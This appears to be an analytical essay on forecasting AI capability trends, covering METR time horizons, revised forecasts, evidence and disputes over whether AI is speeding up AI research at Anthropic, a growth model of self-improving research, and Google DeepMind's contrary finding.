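The 32% is an upper limit for technology in general, because the group mostly studied trends that someone suspected contained jumps. Even so, 0.1% a year is a very low rate.

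Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes a large jump much harder when the trend is fast. At seven months per doubling, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, so a single release would have had to extend a two-hour horizon to more than a century of full-time work. No AI model has come close to that. The two AI trends in the study had no large jumps either. One was chess, where progress was so regular that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out.

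In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, the change coincided with a jump of some size. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking, but the AI record fits it. In Epoch AI's comparison, the trend line for reasoning models started above the old one and rose more steeply. A forecaster who sees a model land well above the trend should therefore take seriously the possibility that later models will also improve faster.

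People who tracked the right measure could also see some jumps coming. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first flew the whole way and the record speed rose about fourfold. The equivalent in AI would be a technique that still does worse than the standard one but is improving faster.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

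Extrapolation did better than the S-curves in 2026, though its forecasts were too low. On 14 January, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

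By 5 March she had abandoned the forecast. Opus 4.6 was already halfway to her median. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take people an estimated eight hours or more, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

METR's November estimate of 40 hours lies between Cotra's two forecasts. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 52 hours by 31 December, roughly one doubling above her first forecast and one below her second. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks and had to estimate most of the human times. Still, one doubling is only a few months of progress. Most of the error in her first forecast came from the growth rate she assumed, which made only a small allowance for a faster trend that was already two years old.

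Cotra also doubted whether the time horizon would remain a useful measure. A person fixing a small bug can't usefully share the work with others, but a project that takes a month can be divided into parts, and one that takes years nearly always can. An AI system that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore handle much longer projects by splitting them up. The horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. She expected splitting to work only partly, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole project.

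### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence for an upward bend is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

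The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. But the researchers warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

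Outsiders can examine the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasons for the 80% estimate. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. The estimate is an informed judgment by people with unusual access, and outsiders can't reproduce it.

Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to explain the scores as a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could show one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same slope before and after. A larger or luckier model could cause a jump like that.

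*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes on LessWrong, raises a different objection. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by a similar factor, Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later, rather than an effect of coding agents.

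That would also explain why the figure for all developers is lower, since OpenAI's models were already improving quickly before October 2025. METR suggested that the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR partly agrees with the objection, because it thinks causes other than AI influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The dispute is mainly over why the faster pace has lasted, and the hidden evidence matters most for that question.

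Time-horizon data don't yet confirm a second acceleration. If the time horizon tracks the index, an index that rises 1.4 times as fast should shorten the doubling time by the same factor, from 89 days to about 64 for models released since 2024. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 110 days. These estimates are rough and come from different tasks, so they can't rule out a modest speed-up, but they don't support one.

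### What a doubling would require

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much more, using METR's public findings. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, c, and methods used to improve at a rate a, then the factor x by which methods must speed up satisfies

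c + x × a = 2 × (c + a), so x = 2 + c/a

If compute and methods contribute equally to AI progress, doubling the overall pace without faster compute growth requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

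Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, close to her figure, but firmer evidence points to a smaller gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times the code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as before. In a simple model where code and all other work matter equally, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output, which is well short of ten. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

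Whether a speed-up then feeds on itself depends on how hard further progress becomes. In the research-growth equation, the growth rate of efficiency A is θ × S^λ × A^(−β), where S is research input. Suppose AI does the research and S grows in proportion to A^φ. Then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λφ − β)

Every improvement makes the next one come faster if λφ is greater than β, and the acceleration fades if it is smaller. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, λ and β are about equal, so the dividing line is a φ of about 1, but nobody has a reliable estimate of φ. If λ and β are both 1, a φ of 1.5 would raise the growth rate by 41% with each doubling of efficiency, and a φ of 0.5 would lower it by 29%.

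Cotra's subtitle mentions superintelligence within a year, which would require the acceleration to compound strongly. The research organisation Forethought examined two obstacles: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run, and training each new generation of models can take months. It concluded that both would slow progress but might not prevent a runaway acceleration, because with better algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less computing power. METR reported no bottleneck in its assessment, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

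Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of change is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

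### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

Google DeepMind looked at its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

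The steady index is better evidence than the 88%, because an engineer can steer an AI system and still finish far sooner than before. The index also makes it harder to argue that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's speedup. Google DeepMind had strong models and used them heavily, so it should have sped up as well. Perhaps it used them less effectively, or perhaps much of Anthropic's gain came from something else.

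Google DeepMind's message soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could have made an important contribution without raising the overall pace if it only made up for ideas becoming harder to find. The company's position could also have changed within weeks. The October finding is based on a measured index, so it remains a better guide than an interview remark to Google DeepMind's progress up to that point.

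Revenue is a poor way to settle the disagreement. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. If a company with 90% of revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and one with 10% grows tenfold, total growth rises from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold and then 6.6-fold, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

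### Telling the causes apart

Each of the three causes of a bend would show up differently in the growth of compute and in what models can do with a given amount of compute.

| What to watch | Late breakthrough | Exhausted inputs | AI-driven acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | continues | slows first | continues |
| Capability at a fixed amount of compute | stalls | still improves at first | improves faster and faster |
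| Developers affected first | most of them at once | those with the least money | those with the best internal models |
| What comes next | a jump, then perhaps a steeper slope | slow growth until spending recovers | a doubling time that keeps shrinking |

A bend caused by inputs running out should be the easiest to predict, because cloud companies publish their capital spending, and chip orders and construction come well before the models that use them. *METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 analysis that predicted growth would slow by 2027, relies on a narrower input, the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning. No one can check that forecast directly unless developers disclose the share.

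If the next breakthrough is late, budgets will keep rising while results disappoint. Reinforcement learning runs would level off at similar performance even with better tasks and larger models, and small models would stop catching up with last year's large ones. Most developers would probably stall together because their research overlaps so much.

The important sign of AI-driven acceleration is a pace that changes more than once. If Anthropic's index is still rising about twice as fast as before at the end of 2027, a delayed gain from reasoning training would explain it as well as research done by AI would. A rise to three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in compute, would be very hard to explain without AI-driven acceleration, as would a similar change at Google DeepMind.

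Faster improvement in one cause of progress can also offset a slowdown in another. If compute and methods contribute equally, halving the growth of compute while doubling the improvement in methods would raise the overall pace by a quarter, and the shortage of compute would not show on the chart. Anthropic's deliberate six-week postponement could also make early 2027 look slow, but a forecaster can allow for it because the company announced the dates.

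Any bend will take time to show in the time horizon. Suppose we can detect a change in a chart this noisy only once the horizon is off the old path by a factor of two. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, detecting the slowdown would take about seven months, so one that began in January 2027 might not be visible until August. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, detecting the change would take four months.
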